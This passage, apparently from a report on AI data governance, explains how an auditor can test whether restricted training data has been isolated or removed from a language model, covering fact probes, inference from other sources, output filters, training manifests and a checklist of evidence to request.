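The models had only 14 million weights, and the method needs access to the weights and a shared set of labels, so it can't be applied directly to a chatbot. It also detects the kind of data used in training more than the particular documents. When the team trained models on random halves of the emotion datasets, each half still matched the dataset it came from. A model trained only on articles that the publisher still licenses could therefore appear to have also trained on the withdrawn ones. Similar datasets can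 also match, and Gobeajă and colleagues describe their results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

### Asking about facts

For confidential records, the facts usually matter more than the wording. The auditor can write questions whose answers appear only in the compartment, then ask the system those questions with the module off. The reference model should answer the same questions, because it may guess some answers correctly, as a retrained model did in the tests of NULLs.

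Whether a model reveals a fact can depend heavily on how the question is asked. One of Wei and colleagues' models could pick out a missing personal detail almost every time when a biography had appeared 16 times and the question supplied the other details, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. They also trained models on chat logs whose authors had different personal traits. Given a username, the model was barely better than chance at picking the right description from ten, but when the question was reversed, the best model picked the right username 34 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore ask for the same fact in several ways.

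Training on paraphrases also let models recall personal details, even though there was no single wording to memorize. A system can therefore pass a test for copied text and still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

A short list of questions covers too little of a subject such as virology, so the auditor should also measure the model's loss on unseen papers, perhaps as a compute ratio, before and after a little fine-tuning. According to Bogen and colleagues, multiple-choice exams also don't test whether the model can reason about the missing information when a user pastes it in.

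### Why removing data may not remove information

Suppose the archive passes every test and its influence really is gone. Bogen and colleagues, who gave the Spiderman example, argue that the system may still produce what the archive contained. Their team included Mitchell, Triantafillou and Kairouz, who wrote the paper on data compartmentalization. They give several more examples:

- A model may generate a phone number absent from its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
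- CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can produce something close to Mickey Mouse. Its training data included people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World.
- If a user supplies a person's address and other details, a model may infer the person's health from similar patients, even though the developer has removed that person's records.

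Removing more data might prevent some of this, but it is hard to decide where to stop. A model can derive formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, and few people would want to remove all school chemistry from the training data.

Compartments address part of the argument. Bogen and colleagues observe that developers seldom organize training data by where it came from, which makes it hard to find everything a deletion request covers. Careful labels make that data easier to find. A wide boundary also has less of a downside, because approved users keep access to whatever the developer moves into a module. The permission check can stop the system's own datastore from supplying a removed fact.

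The rest of the argument is still valid. A photograph of somebody beside Mickey Mouse may be correctly assigned to the open compartment, no access policy can stop a user from pasting in a document, and even non-interference doesn't rule out inference.

Whether isolation is enough depends on the rule. If a contract forbids using the publisher's files, inferring a fact from other sources doesn't break it. A patient who mainly objects that her notes were used without her consent may also be satisfied by their removal. But if the aim is to keep anyone from learning her diagnosis or how to make a weapon, the developer also has to control the model's outputs.

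An output filter has to detect the material it blocks, so the developer may have trained it on the news archive. If so, some of the archive's influence remains in the system after the module is removed. The filter can also hide a leak in the model's weights. The auditor should therefore test the model with its filters off, then test the complete service.

### Evidence about the training process

Output tests can disprove a claim of exact isolation but can't prove it. Suppose an auditor tries to extract 10,000 randomly chosen articles and recovers none. That result is still consistent with a true extraction rate of up to about 0.03 percent, or 300 articles in an archive of a million. The test also doesn't measure how much the model learned from articles it can't reproduce.

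Evidence about the training process can fill this gap. The auditor needs a data manifest, which lists every file in a training run with its digital fingerprint, and a log that connects the run to the weights it produced. The auditor can then compare the core's weights before and after the module's training to check that the training didn't change them. The manifest for the core's own training must also show that the archive wasn't included. With a log like Abdullah X's, an auditor could repeat part of the run and compare the resulting weights with those in the log.

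A complete manifest can still list a restricted article as open text if the developer's classifier mislabeled it. A test based only on the restricted compartment will also miss the article. The auditor should therefore search the open text for articles from the publisher's own catalogue. No such catalogue exists for dangerous knowledge, so independent experts have to read a sample of the open text, including documents that were hard for the classifier to label.

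In FlexOlmo, the data owners control this evidence because the developer never sees their files. If a newspaper included agency articles it had no right to license, only its own manifest would show this.

Output tests can still reveal mistakes in the records. If the system reproduces a marker with the module off, a copy of the marked text reached another part of the system, even if the manifest doesn't list one there.

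### What an auditor should ask for

- **Manifests for every trained part, including the router and filters.** Without them, the auditor can't tell whether restricted text entered by another route.
- **The labelling rules and a sample of the open text, chosen by the auditor.** Without these, nobody outside the company knows how much restricted text the developer mislabelled.
- **Training logs and fingerprints of the weights.** If these are missing, the manifests may describe a different model from the one in service.
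- **A reference model or an agreed substitute.** Without one, it is unclear whether a recovered passage came from the compartment or was a good guess.
- **Results with the module on, and from a deliberately overfitted model.** Without them, a clean result may only mean that the test was too weak.
- **Markers planted by somebody other than the developer.** Without them, the auditor has no independent check on whether the records are complete.
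- **Access to the model with its filters off.** Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the knowledge is missing from the weights or only blocked from the answers.
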